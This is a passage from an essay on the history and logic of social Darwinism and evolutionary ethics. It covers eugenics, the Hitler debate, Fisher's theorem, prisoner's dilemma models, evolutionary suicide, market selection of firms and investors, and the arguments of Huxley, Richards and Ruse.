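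Eugenicists could reply that modern medicine and charity were like a warm barn, where a breed of sheep may multiply even if it would die out on a hillside. The people who were multiplying would then be fit only for present conditions, and a nation full of them might collapse when conditions got harder. This worry is coherent, but it would take evidence to show that it was true of any real group. It also gives fitness in an imagined environment more weight than fitness in the actual one. A eugenicist has to explain why, since anyone could choose an environment in which their own relatives would come out ahead.

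In practice, eugenicists judged people by standards other than competitive success. Leonard remarks that their ranking of people matched traditional prejudices rather well. Galton counted a man as talented if he had a distinguished reputation, and reformers classed whole nationalities as inferior because they were poor or worked for low wages. Eugenicists made these judgements first, then proposed breeding as the remedy when the people they ranked lower were having more children. So they did not really infer that whatever wins is good. Like Huxley's gardener, who pulls up weeds because they are winning, they wanted to stop the winners, and they explained no better than he did how to decide which ones to stop.

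### One premise and several policies

Carnegie, Pearson and Galton all believed that a race improves when its fittest members prevail. From this Carnegie concluded that the government should leave competition between businesses alone. Pearson concluded that Britain should have fewer class differences and an empire, and Galton's American followers concluded that states should decide who could have children. No one can tell from this premise which of these policies to support, because it doesn't specify who the members are or what counts as fair competition.

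People could appeal to the survival of the fittest both to support and to oppose the same policy, such as the British law of 1906 that let local authorities feed poor schoolchildren at public expense. Parliament passed it after army doctors had turned away many Boer War recruits as unfit. Someone thinking of competition between individuals would say that the law shelters the weak and penalises thrifty parents, while someone thinking of competition between nations would say that it makes the country stronger. No fact about evolution will settle which of them is right.

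The American sociologist Lester Ward was a leading critic of laissez-faire, but he also wrote in 1903 that war had been "the chief and leading condition of human progress". Later readers would expect to find these positions in opposite camps. Peter Kropotkin used the same biology to argue for anarchism. Richard Hofstadter, the historian who did most to make social Darwinism notorious, himself called Darwinism "a neutral instrument, capable of supporting opposite ideologies".

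A defender of any of these policies could still be right, but would need other reasons. Carnegie gave one such reason, cheap goods, and his appeal to the survival of the fittest added little to it except the impression that science had already settled the matter.

### How the label spread

Almost nobody in these debates called himself a social Darwinist. Hodgson (2024), in *Social Darwinism Revisited*, searched academic journals in several languages on JSTOR and found the term in only 126 articles and reviews up to 1939. The earliest, from 1877, concerned landholding in Ireland. In 1880 a French anarchist, Émile Gautier, used the term against people who defended capitalism in Darwin's name, but most of the early users were critics of nationalism and war, writing in French or Italian. Hodgson's earlier search of English-language journals, in *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*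 (2004), found only one writer who used the term for a view of his own, a eugenicist named Colin Wells. The historian Robert Bannister, who led the revision of the standard story, counted only four uses in the New York Times before 1940.

The meaning of "Social Darwinism" changed in the 1930s. According to Hodgson, the sociologist Talcott Parsons broadened it in 1932 to cover any use of Darwin's ideas in social science, and in 1933 Bernhard Stern, a Marxist, was the first to apply it to Sumner. Hofstadter's *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944) opened with chapters presenting Spencer and Sumner as the leading examples. Leonard found the term in 4,236 articles and reviews from 1944 to 2007, a third of which also mention Spencer or Sumner.

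Hodgson and Leonard both point to Hofstadter's politics. He had briefly belonged to the Communist Party, and in 1939 he wrote that he hated capitalism "and everything that goes with it". That may explain his choice of targets, but it doesn't show that he misread them. Checking his quotations is a better test. Reason checked Spencer's remark about people too weak to survive, that "it is best they should die". Hofstadter left out the start of the next paragraph, where Spencer says it is proper for people's spontaneous sympathy to soften the process. The omission is serious because it makes Spencer sound as if he opposed all help. But the missing sentence doesn't withdraw the remark, and Spencer still opposed help from the state.

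Leonard also criticizes Hofstadter, but he finds two accounts of social Darwinism in Hofstadter's book. In one, Hofstadter uses the term as an insult for free-market economics. In the other, he records, though incompletely, that many of the reformers he admired supported eugenics, racism or empire. Readers remembered the first account, and the term came to cover everything that a liberal of the 1940s disliked, including combinations of views that few people had held. In 2007 the New York Times reported that Spencer had used evolution to justify colonialism and imperialism, and a week later it printed a correction saying that he opposed both.

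The revisionists are right that the term "social Darwinism" was rare, and largely right about Sumner and Spencer. Their case is weaker when they treat the rarity of the term as evidence that social Darwinism itself was rare. Leonard himself grants that this doesn't follow, and historians call medieval societies feudal although nobody at the time described himself that way. Hodgson also searched academic journals, while Carnegie wrote for a general magazine and Bernhardi for the book-buying public. Hodgson does have a good objection to historians who choose a definition first and then look for people who fit it. The political theorist Mike Hawkins defined social Darwinism in 1997 as a world view with five elements, among them a belief that biological laws extend to culture. Hodgson replies that Kropotkin would fit this definition, and perhaps Marx and Engels too.

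It is safer to ask whether each person inferred worth from success in a struggle, and which competitors they meant. Carnegie, Pearson and Bernhardi made this inference, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on Hofstadter's selection of their words. Sumner made it occasionally. Seager and Meeker did not, though their policies harmed more people than any of Sumner's essays.

### Darwin and the Nazis

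Historians disagree most fiercely about Hitler. The American historian Richard Weikart argued in *From Darwin to Hitler* (2004) that Darwinism had weakened the traditional belief that human life is sacred and so helped prepare the way for Nazi policy. He calls the Darwinian basis of Nazi racial ideology "patently obvious", a remark that Richards and Wilson quote at the start of their discussion in *Was Hitler a Darwinian?* Weikart says he does not consider Darwinism the only cause, and in *Response to Robert Richards' lecture* he complains that Richards ignores the qualifications in his introduction.

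That critic, the historian of science Robert Richards, rejects the usual view that Darwin's theory inspired Hitler by way of the German biologist Ernst Haeckel. In *Was Hitler a Darwinian?*, he argues that Nazi racism drew on older writers. The French aristocrat Arthur de Gobineau had published his theory of unequal races in the 1850s, before the *Origin of Species*, and Houston Stewart Chamberlain, whom Hitler admired, rejected Darwin's theory. In 1935 German officials issued guidelines for removing books promoting "primitive Darwinism" from libraries. Weikart has replied that Richards makes serious historical mistakes.

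Each side has evidence the other can't dismiss. Hodgson adds that *Mein Kampf* mentions neither Darwin nor evolution, but that depends partly on translation, since the German word *Entwicklung* means both "evolution" and "development". The book is full of talk about struggle and nature favouring the strong, though a person can pick up such ideas from newspapers and speeches without accepting that species change. Sherratt (2014) similarly concludes in *Was Hitler a Darwinian?*, a review of Richards's book, that the Nazis used ideas from evolutionary theory even if they did not adopt the whole theory.

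Critics often mention that Weikart is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes the theory of intelligent design. That is a reason to check his quotations, but it doesn't refute his argument. A better objection concerns his remark, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Severing the link between Darwin and Nazism*, that if everything is a product of chance, there are no grounds for criticising Hitler. People's grounds for condemning murder were never facts about how species arose, so a new account of the origin of species can't remove those grounds. Weikart assumes, as Bernhardi did, that moral standards have to come from nature.

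Hitler still applied his own standard when Germany was losing the war. In March 1945, according to his armaments minister, Albert Speer, he said that the German people had proved the weaker and that the future belonged to the stronger people of the East. He said there was no need to consider what the Germans would need for even the most primitive existence, and he ordered the destruction of the country's remaining railways, factories and supplies.

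## What selection increases in biology and in markets, 1930 onward

Carnegie, Pearson and Galton all assumed, without trying to prove it, that a population improves when its fittest members prevail. In 1930 the English geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher published a theorem that looked like a proof. Fisher was also a eugenicist, and in the later chapters of his book, *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, he argued that civilisations decline because their ablest families have too few children. The theorem covers reproducing populations of any kind. It doesn't show that selection always raises fitness, though biologists took about forty years to understand why. Even if it did, the argument from winning to goodness would still need the bridge premise.

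### Fisher's theorem and what he meant by it

According to the theorem, the rate at which fitness increases at any moment equals the genetic variance in fitness at that moment. Variance is the average of the squared differences between each individual and the mean. In the earlier example, 50 As leave 3 offspring each and 50 Bs leave 2. The mean is 2.5 and every animal differs from it by 0.5, so the variance is 0.25. In the next generation 60% of the animals are As and the mean is 2.6. The rise of 0.1 equals the variance divided by the old mean. (Fisher treated fitness as a continuous growth rate, which makes the division unnecessary.) The mean keeps rising, more and more slowly, until only As remain. The variance is then zero and the mean stays at 3.

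Fisher counted only the inherited differences that come from adding up the effects of separate genes, because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation.

A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness never falls. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, and some accelerationists, who want faster technical and economic growth, still appeal to it. According to *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner 2017), biologists at first accepted uncritically that mean fitness never falls, but decades later they encountered simple models in which it fell from one generation to the next, and many decided that the theorem was not generally correct.

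Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that Fisher's theorem is true but covers only part of the change in mean fitness. He divided that change into a part due to natural selection and a part due to changes in the environment. To find the selection part, he held each gene's average effect on fitness fixed and let only the gene frequencies change. He counted everything else as environmental. The variance in Fisher's theorem equals only the selection part. Fisher had usually left out the words "due to natural selection", apparently because he thought they were obvious.

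Price had good evidence for this reading. Fisher believed that a species' average growth rate has to stay close to zero, since otherwise the species would die out or overrun the earth, so he can't also have believed that the rate always rises.

Fisher's "environment" also included crowding, the way genes affect one another, and even changes in how common the genes are. He thought other species mattered more than climate, and *Host–parasite coevolution*, a later study of how hosts and their parasites evolve together, quotes him on this. If rabbits and foxes both get faster, both have improved by the standard of their grandparents' day, but the foxes catch no more rabbits than before.

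Price concluded that selection always improves a species' ability "to live under the conditions that existed an instant earlier". But those conditions change, and the standard of fitness changes with them. He thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall under natural selection as to rise. This disappointed him, and he called for a theorem about improvement by some fixed standard.

Biologists still disagree about how much the theorem matters. According to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, mathematical population geneticists generally agree that it is true but that nobody has yet found its biological significance. Gardner thinks they are looking for the wrong thing. He argues that the theorem, by isolating the part of the change that selection causes directly, explains why organisms look as if they were designed to maximise their own fitness. This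 is a good defence of the theorem as a guide to what legs and eyes are for, but it doesn't show that populations get better.

### A prisoner's dilemma

A simple model shows how a population can decline while its fitter members keep winning. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, starts from an equation that gives the rate at which a type's share of the population changes:

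dp/dt = p × (f − f̄)

In the replicator equation, p is the type's share, f is its fitness and f̄ is the mean fitness of the population. Fitness now means a growth rate, and it can depend on the mix of types present. A type with above-average fitness spreads, at a speed that depends on how far its fitness exceeds the mean and how common the type already is.

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If one cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors score lower than two cooperators. In the biological version, animals inherit one behaviour or the other rather than choosing it, and they meet at random. Each type grows in number at a rate equal to its average score.

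Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator gets 3 from each cooperator it meets and nothing from defectors, so it averages 3x. A defector gets 5 from each cooperator and 1 from each other defector, so it averages 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The population mean is 1 + 3x − x².

When 90% of the animals cooperate, a cooperator scores 2.7, a defector scores 4.6, and the mean score is 2.89. Cooperators score 0.19 below the mean, so their share falls at a rate of 0.9 × 0.19, or 0.171 per unit of time.

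That fall changes the mean in two ways. First, defectors scoring 4.6 replace cooperators scoring 2.7, a gain of 1.9 per replacement. If scores stayed fixed, this would raise the mean at a rate of 1.9 × 0.171 = 0.325, which is Fisher's term and equals the variance in the scores. Second, every animal's score falls because it meets fewer cooperators. Each cooperator's score falls at a rate of 3 × 0.171 and each defector's at 4 × 0.171, which, averaged across the population, lowers the mean at a rate of 0.530. Together, the two effects lower the mean at a rate of 0.205.

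The same sums for other mixtures come out like this:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Mean | Change due to selection | Change due to worse company | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 | +0.325 | −0.530 | −0.205 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | +0.563 | −1.313 | −0.750 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 | +0.109 | −0.386 | −0.277 |

In this negative-sum competition, the selection term is positive in every row, but the mean score falls in every row. It starts near 3, when almost everyone cooperates, and ends at 1, when nobody does. The first few defectors score nearly 5, but their descendants score 1.

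Fisher's division is useful bookkeeping, but selection caused the damage that is counted as environmental in it. The environment here consists only of the other players, and they changed because defectors were winning. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* makes the general point that Fisher's theorem can't fully account for how selection changes mean fitness, because selection also alters the average effects of the genes.

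Baez offers a better way to read the variance in fitness, as a measure of how fast a population changes rather than how much it improves. He squares the rate of change of each type's share, divides by the share, and adds up the results. At 90% cooperators that is 0.171²/0.9 + 0.171²/0.1, or 0.325, the same as the variance. This sum is the square of what he calls the Fisher speed, and he proves that it always equals the variance in fitness. He also relates it to information, since a population under selection behaves a little like someone learning from experience, though in this case it learns that defectors are fitter than cooperators.

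Competition needn't go this way. If the type that spreads takes nothing from its neighbours, as with an inherited resistance to frost, the mean can rise with it. But many contests in nature are partly of the harmful kind. Forest trees grow tall mostly because their neighbours do. If they all stopped at half the height, the forest would catch about the same sunlight and the trees would need much less wood, but a tree that stopped on its own would die in the shade.

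*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. In this model, too, fitness can fall unless mutations are very rare.

### Evolutionary suicide

The defectors in the table end up worse off but alive, because every score is positive. Now suppose all the animals also die at a rate of 2, which subtracts 2 from every score. The gap between the types is the same, so defectors take over as before. But a population made up only of cooperators now grows at a rate of 1, while one made up only of defectors shrinks at a rate of 1. Once cooperators fall below about 38%, the whole population shrinks, and the defectors' share keeps rising until the population dies out.

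Biologists call this evolutionary suicide, or sometimes Darwinian extinction. Models produce it quite easily. In *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism*, tumour cells compete for sugar, and some break it down by a fast, wasteful method that gives off lactic acid. The tumour grows at first, but in one version of the model, when these cells reach about 10% of the total, the acid kills cells faster than the tumour can replace them.

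Selection can harm a population even where it usually helps. In one model of how animals choose where to settle, *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, selection mostly smooths out booms and crashes. But some species can't recover once their numbers fall below a certain threshold, perhaps because the survivors can't find mates. In such species, selection can gradually change settling behaviour until the population swings so widely that a crash takes it below the threshold.

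Evidence from real populations is thinner. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, another modelling study, notes that empirical researchers have paid the subject little attention. One exception is a laboratory study by Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer, published in 2003. They worked with a soil bacterium whose cells gather when starving and cooperate to form spores, though most of the cells die without becoming spores. Cheating strains produced more than their share of the spores. When the researchers put mixed populations through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth, some cheats persisted and others died out, and in some mixtures the cheats caused the whole population to die out.

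*Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as possible cases where selection favours individuals with a trait that makes their species more likely to go extinct over longer periods. These long-term cases are harder to establish, because a species can die out for many reasons and nobody can rerun its history.

### When cooperators win

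Selection has nonetheless produced ants, wolf packs and the cooperating cells of a body, so something must sometimes reverse the result. Kropotkin did not explain this, but later biologists found several mechanisms, all of which make a cooperator more likely than a defector to receive cooperation.

Helping can spread among relatives because they tend to carry the same genes. In Gardner's version of a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, helping spreads if rB > C, where C is what the helper loses, B is what the other animal gains, and r is how closely the two are related. An animal that gives up 1 offspring so that a full sibling can raise 3 more meets the condition, since r is ½ and half of 3 is more than 1. The same sacrifice for a first cousin does not meet it, since r is only ⅛.

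Kinship can also keep cooperators from dying out in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose half of all meetings are with one's own type, the rest are random, and 90% of the population cooperates. A cooperator then scores half of 3 plus half of 2.7, or 2.85, and a defector scores half of 1 plus half of 4.6, or 2.80. Cooperators also score higher at every other mixture, so they take over.

Repeated meetings can sustain cooperation between unrelated animals, provided they remember how a partner behaved. Suppose a copier cooperates on the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. Two copiers get 30 points each from ten rounds. Against a permanent defector, a copier loses the first round and gets 9 in all, while the defector gets 14. Two permanent defectors get 10 each. With these payoffs, copiers beat defectors once they make up more than one-seventeenth of the population. If everyone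 knows which round is the last, defecting on it gives a higher score, so cooperation is safer when the end is uncertain. This kind of cooperation also fails among strangers who meet only once.

Competition between groups can raise the overall share of cooperators even as their share falls within every group. In an example with two groups of 100, one has 90 cooperators and the other has 10, and each individual's score is its number of offspring. The first group produces 243 cooperating offspring and 46 defecting ones, and the second produces 3 and 126. Cooperators fall from 90% to 84% in the first group and from 10% to about 2% in the second, but rise from 50% to 59% overall because the more cooperative group grows much more. If the groups then stay apart, defectors eventually take over both. To persist, cooperators need something that keeps re-creating groups with many cooperators, such as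 new colonies that start from a few founders.

Biologists disagree about how often that happens in nature. *The Meaning of Death*, a review of cell suicide in parasites, holds that selection adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances, and that competition within a group usually destroys the common good.

These conditions favor cooperation whether or not it is kind, and Darwin's slave-making ants easily satisfy the first. But the outcome of selection depends heavily on who interacts with whom and for how long, and people can change some of that in human societies.

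### Firms

Economists took up selection because they assumed in their textbooks that firms maximise profit, although businessmen clearly didn't know the figures they would need to do it.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, suggested doing without the assumption that firms maximise profit. An owner choosing between a safe venture and a risky one faces a range of possible profits from each. Because the ranges overlap, the aim of maximising profit doesn't determine which he should choose. Economists can still study which firms survive without knowing how owners choose. In Alchian's account, the survivors are the firms that make some profit, however they came to make it.

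Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might take their drivers for shrewd planners. If the petrol moves to another road, a different set of drivers will look shrewd. Similarly, Alchian thought, an economist could predict that a rise in wages would reduce the labour per machine in an industry, even if every employer said he had changed nothing, because the firms that used the most labour per machine would be the most likely to fail.

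Alchian argued that a firm has only to do better than its actual rivals to survive, as a runner can win a race in which everyone is loafing. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote. A surviving firm may also have been lucky. To show this, he borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is back to even. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, each with one player who had been ahead the whole time. A firm's hundred years in business is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many firms started.

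Firms also learn by copying successful ones and by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this would lead them to the best possible methods. He compared a firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of the rock it is on but might have to go down first to reach the top of the heap.

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. He argued that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns, because those that don't will lose resources and disappear unless someone outside keeps them going. He compared them to expert billiard players, who don't know the mathematics of angles but shoot as if they did, since otherwise they wouldn't be experts. Friedman relied more on the hypothesis's record of predicting what firms do, but people remember the selection argument and have often attributed it to Alchian as well. *One analogy can hide another*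 (2009) notes that evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both claim Alchian's article as their own.

Friedman's argument needs more than Alchian's. Some firm in the industry must already have found something close to the best method, because selection can only spread methods that exist, and the firm must keep using it. The economist Sidney Winter pointed out in 1964 that a firm which earns high profits by accident and expands on the proceeds won't spread the method behind them unless it goes on using it. Natural selection similarly requires that offspring resemble their parents. *A Tale of Two Classics* compares Friedman with biologists who explain every trait as an adaptation without testing other explanations, and the comparison seems fair. Some industries probably do meet Friedman's conditions. A corner shop with thin margins and a rival across the road has little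 room for inefficient methods, whereas a patent can protect a firm that uses them for twenty years.

Even where selection favours firms that maximise profit, the market as a whole may not behave as if every firm did. Blume and Easley (2002) treat these as separate questions in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. New inefficient firms may enter as fast as old ones leave, and the prices buyers pay depend on the actual mixture of firms.

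### Investors

The case for selection looks stronger in financial markets, where mistakes cost money directly. If investors with accurate beliefs keep winning from the rest, they should end up with nearly all the money, and prices should come to reflect what they know. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis.

A betting game shows why it is plausible. Anna and Ben have 50 coins each and bet on a weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Before each toss, they both bet all their money, divided between heads and tails. They then split the pot in proportion to what each bet on the side that came up. Anna believes the true odds and puts 60% of her money on heads. Ben thinks heads comes up 80% of the time and puts 80% of his on it. Ben therefore wins money from Anna on heads and loses money to her on tails. After ten tosses with six heads and four tails, Anna has 74% of the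 money, and after another ten like them she has 89%. The chance of heads implied by their bets would have moved from 70% towards the true 60%, and if it served as a public forecast, it might be useful to people who never bet.

If Anna instead spends a fifth of her money after every toss while Ben spends a twentieth, she loses. After ten tosses she has only about a third of the money they have left, and her share keeps shrinking. Her forecasts are as good as before, but Ben's extra saving more than makes up for what his mistakes cost him.

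Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, in which people can buy a contract that pays out on any event. They proved that whether someone's consumption survives in the long run or dwindles to nothing depends only on their beliefs and their discount factor, which is how much weight they give to the future. Between two equally patient people, the one who learns the truth has the advantage.

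In 1992 the same economists had found that good sense is less closely linked to survival when people save at fixed rates. The investors whose wealth grows fastest over the long run then take over the market, and they need not be the ones who best pursue their own aims. For example, a bet might double the stake 60% of the time and otherwise lose it. Someone who knows the odds and wants the highest expected wealth should bet everything every time. After ten rounds the expected wealth is about six times the original stake, but the chance of having anything left is 0.6%. A more cautious investor who understood the odds less well would very probably outlast this one.

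Blume and Easley's 2006 result also fails when markets are incomplete, as real ones always are. A farmer who wrongly expects a drought every year might save hard to prepare for it. If drought insurance were available, a neighbour with better forecasts could sell it to him and slowly collect his money. But if the district has no market for it, she can't profit from his mistake, and his extra savings make him rich. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices* gives the same explanation, that without the right contracts, better-informed traders can't exploit the others.

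Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, also found a counterexample to one of the theorems, which gave a sufficient condition for a trader to vanish. Kogan, Ross and colleagues showed that the market selection hypothesis holds if either the economy's resources or people's aversion to risk stays within fixed bounds, and that it can't be extended much further. So in some markets, growing wealth is evidence of accurate beliefs, after allowing for saving.

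### Wealth and welfare

In all these models the market selects for the accumulation of wealth. Wealth is good for its owner mostly because of what it can buy, so a person who never spends it may win the competition and get little out of it. Anna's share shrank because she spent her money. If she spent it on her children's schooling or her own enjoyment, she may have lived better than Ben, though an economist who measured only their shares would record her as a failure.

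A firm's profit can also differ from the good it does. A dye works that tips its waste into the river has lower costs than one that treats it, so it is more likely to survive. If the towns along a river all have dye works, competition between them can work like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each owner gains by dumping but the dirty water leaves every town worse off. In Alchian's example, the travellers who keep going are those on the road with petrol, and somebody decides where the petrol goes. Similarly, a charge for dumping changes which firms make a profit, and the market will then select clean firms as impersonally as it selected dirty ones. Competition can be very good at finding cheap ways to meet the conditions for survival, and defenders of the process claim are right to value that, but people still have to judge the conditions by some other standard. Friedrich Hayek later argued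 that selection among societies could supply the rules as well.

Economists call an allocation Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Under certain conditions, including complete markets, competition leads to such allocations, and people sometimes cite this as proof that markets produce what is best. Blume and Easley's theorem is about these allocations, and in them some people's consumption falls towards zero because they were impatient or mistaken. The outcome is still Pareto optimal, since the only way to help them is to take something from someone else.

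Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, proposed a different criterion for judging financial markets when people disagree about the facts. If two people bet on next year's harvest, each expects to gain, so the usual criterion counts both as better off. But at least one of them is wrong about the odds, and the bet can't make the harvest any bigger. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. By the new criterion, some limits on borrowing and trading are desirable. Such limits can protect people from losing everything through their mistakes, and they also prevent the market from driving those people out.

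## Defenders of evolutionary standards after Moore, 1943–1988

Selection increases some things and decreases others, so anyone who wants to use evolution as a guide has to say which of its results people should follow. The biologist Julian Huxley tried to do this in his 1943 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, forty years after Moore's attack on Spencer. His grandfather T. H. Huxley had set ethics against evolution in the same lecture series fifty years earlier, but Julian thought he could reconcile the two.

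### Julian Huxley and the direction of evolution

Julian Huxley (1943), in *Evolutionary ethics*, began by explaining the feeling of obligation with the psychoanalysis of his day. On this account, a small child loves its mother but also hates her when she thwarts it, and when it represses the hatred, a sense of guilt remains. He thought this was why duties feel absolute even to people who disagree about what their duties are. But they can't use a theory of guilt to decide who is right, so he looked for a standard in the history of life.

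He had laid the basis for this argument a year earlier in *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis*, a survey that joined Darwin's theory to genetics. There he compared the groups of animals that had each in turn spread widely, and concluded that the later ones had more control over their environment and more independence of it. A lizard slows down on a cold morning, while a mammal stays warm and can hunt at night. Human beings have gone further, with fire, clothes and ploughs, and they can teach their children what they have learned.

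Huxley used "progress" to mean a rise in the highest level that any living thing had reached, so the vast numbers of bacteria did not count against it. He didn't claim that all evolution is progress. A tapeworm is well adapted but has lost most of its organs, and a horse's foot suits running so closely that it is unlikely to become anything else. He believed that only the human line could still progress, and that it might fail.

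He then drew a standard from this trend. In human beings, he said, evolution has produced creatures that find some experiences worth having for their own sake. It is therefore right to realise new possibilities of this kind, to respect individuals and help them to develop, and to build a society in which this can go on. His argument, put briefly, is:

1. Over the history of life, the most advanced creatures have gained control over their environment and independence of it.
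2. In human beings, this trend has led to experiences that people value for their own sake.
3. So it is right to carry the trend further.

Huxley's view improves on Spencer's in one respect, because it does not need Spencer's claim that life brings more pleasure than pain. Huxley could admit that most animals have miserable lives and still value what the evolutionary trend has led to.

### Broad's question

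The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed the lecture at length in *Mind* (*Critical Notices*, 1944). He granted that facts about evolution can help someone who already knows what is good to predict the effects of his acts, but argued that no one can learn from them which things are good in themselves. He also pointed out that the history of life contains many trends, and asked why this one should set the standard.

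The number of insect and parasite species has also grown over the long run, and nobody thinks that people ought to promote either trend. In *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949), the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson considered many possible measures of progress and found that which organisms count as most advanced depends on the measure. He concluded that progress had happened in evolution but was not essential to it, and that people have to work out their ethics for themselves. Maienschein and Ruse (2010), in *Evolutionary Ethics in the Twentieth Century*, quote the historian John Greene's remark that if Julian Huxley was the Spencer of twentieth-century Darwinism, Simpson may in some ways have been its T. H. Huxley.

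Even the two halves of Huxley's measure, control over the environment and independence of it, can give opposite rankings. A woman in a modern city can heat and light her flat and fill a bath, so she controls her surroundings far better than a desert herder does. But she is less independent of them, because if the pumps and power stations stopped for a month, she would be in serious trouble and the herder might not notice. Somebody has to decide how much each half counts before saying which of them is further along, and fossil evidence doesn't help with that decision. Spencer had the same difficulty when he multiplied the length of life by its breadth.

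Huxley's best reply to Broad is the second step of his argument, that he chose this trend because it led to experiences people value. That is a sensible reason, but it means he used the values to choose the trend, so the trend can't justify the values. If a disease left people twice as good at engineering but unable to enjoy music or friendship, control and independence would both rise. By those two standards alone, Huxley would have had to welcome the disease. He would surely have called it a disaster, judging by the worth of music and friendship.

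His principle of respect for individuals raises the same problem. He was speaking during a war against a government with great control over its environment, and the principle clearly condemns that government. But the principle doesn't follow from the trend. Someone could accept the fossil record and still reject all three of Huxley's principles, and a humanist who had never heard of it could accept them. The principles also didn't settle which inherited differences make a person better, a question the eugenicists had left open. Huxley was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society and later its president.

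The geneticist C. H. Waddington was less careful than Huxley. In the early 1940s he argued that the direction of evolution simply is the good, on any realistic understanding of the word. A lecturer in the Gifford series on religion and philosophy called Huxley's version "rather sophisticated and eclectic" and Waddington's much blunter. "Eclectic" is fair, because Huxley's standard is convincing only where he adds values from elsewhere. Waddington adds no such values, so his version is consistent but open to Moore's question of whether the direction of evolution is good.

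### Richards and the thunder

In *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* (1986), the historian of science Robert Richards tried a different approach. He argued from human nature as evolution had shaped it, not from a claim that evolution is heading somewhere good. He took up Darwin's view that selection among families and tribes gave human beings a settled disposition to care for the good of their community. He treated this as a hypothesis and asked what would follow for ethics if it were true.

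His main argument has three steps:

1. Evolution has formed human beings to act for the good of their community.
2. Acting for the good of the community is what people mean by acting morally.
3. So human beings ought to act for the good of their community.

Richards knew that this derives an "ought" from an "is", but he thought the step was harmless because people take it all the time. Someone who sees lightning says that there ought to be thunder, meaning that the cause has occurred and will produce its usual effect unless something interferes. If evolution has built people to care for one another, he argued, then in the same sense they ought to do so.

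The trouble is that "ought" has at least two uses. "The train ought to be here by six" is a forecast. If the train comes at seven, the forecast was mistaken or a signal failed, but the train is not at fault. "You ought to have told her the truth" is a moral judgment. It is made to someone who didn't tell the truth, and his failure to do so is no evidence against the judgment.

Suppose a man walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond. On Richards's account, it was reasonable to expect him to wade in, since people are naturally disposed to help. When he doesn't, an observer may conclude that something interfered, perhaps that he was drunk or that his disposition was unusually weak. This explains his failure as one would explain lightning without thunder, but it doesn't show that he did wrong. The argument wouldn't apply at all to a man born without the disposition, since nobody would have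 grounds to expect him to help. Some philosophers accept that such a man isn't responsible for what he does. But an account of "ought" should still allow us to say that the child needed saving.

The argument works equally well for bad dispositions. If selection has disposed men to hit back when insulted, then a man who has just been insulted ought, in the thunder sense, to throw a punch. Richards can answer that throwing a punch isn't what people mean by acting morally. That is a good answer, but it relies on step 2, which is not a claim about evolution. Step 2 supplies the moral content, and because it is a claim about the meaning of a word, Moore's test applies to it. If a soldier in a raiding tribe serves his community by burning the next village, everyone in the tribe can agree that he served it well, and one of them can still ask whether he acted rightly.

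Richards might reply that people come to see that their community is larger than the tribe as they learn more about their neighbours. Darwin had said the same about sympathy. Perhaps people do learn this, but on this theory selection favoured loyalty to one's own group against others. So if the wider loyalty is better, something other than its origin makes it better.

Richards had another argument that is harder to dismiss. Every justification has to stop somewhere. If someone asks why pain matters, or why people should keep promises, a philosopher will sooner or later appeal to what thoughtful people find they can't deny. Richards pointed out that an evolutionist may appeal to the same convictions and can also explain why people share them. He seems right that evolutionary ethics is therefore no worse off than its rivals. But this gives it no advantage over them, because the justification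 now rests on the convictions and not on how people came to have them. Someone who believed that God had given everyone the same convictions could use them in the same way.

The Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson thought the convictions were at odds. In *Sociobiology* (1975) he proposed that scientists temporarily take ethics out of philosophers' hands and "biologicize" it. As Fieser explains, he expected none of the moral progress that Spencer had promised, because selection had left people with loyalties to themselves, their families and their tribes that would always conflict. Such conflicts are a problem that people want a moral standard to solve. The philosopher Michael Ruse, who wrote with Wilson in the 1980s, drew the opposite conclusion from the same biology. He held that evolution explains why people believe in objective duties but can't justify the belief, that nothing else can either,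 and that the belief is a useful illusion. In *Evolutionary Ethics* (1988), he calls the subject "an old and disreputable notion". Another of the Gifford Lectures had long before considered the view that there are no obligations, only more and less evolved acts, and had denied that Spencer or T. H. Huxley meant this. Ruse's critics reply that selection also explains why people see trees, and trees exist. He could answer that trees help to explain why people see them, while duties play no part in his explanation of why people believe in duties.

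### Hayek on rules that nobody designed

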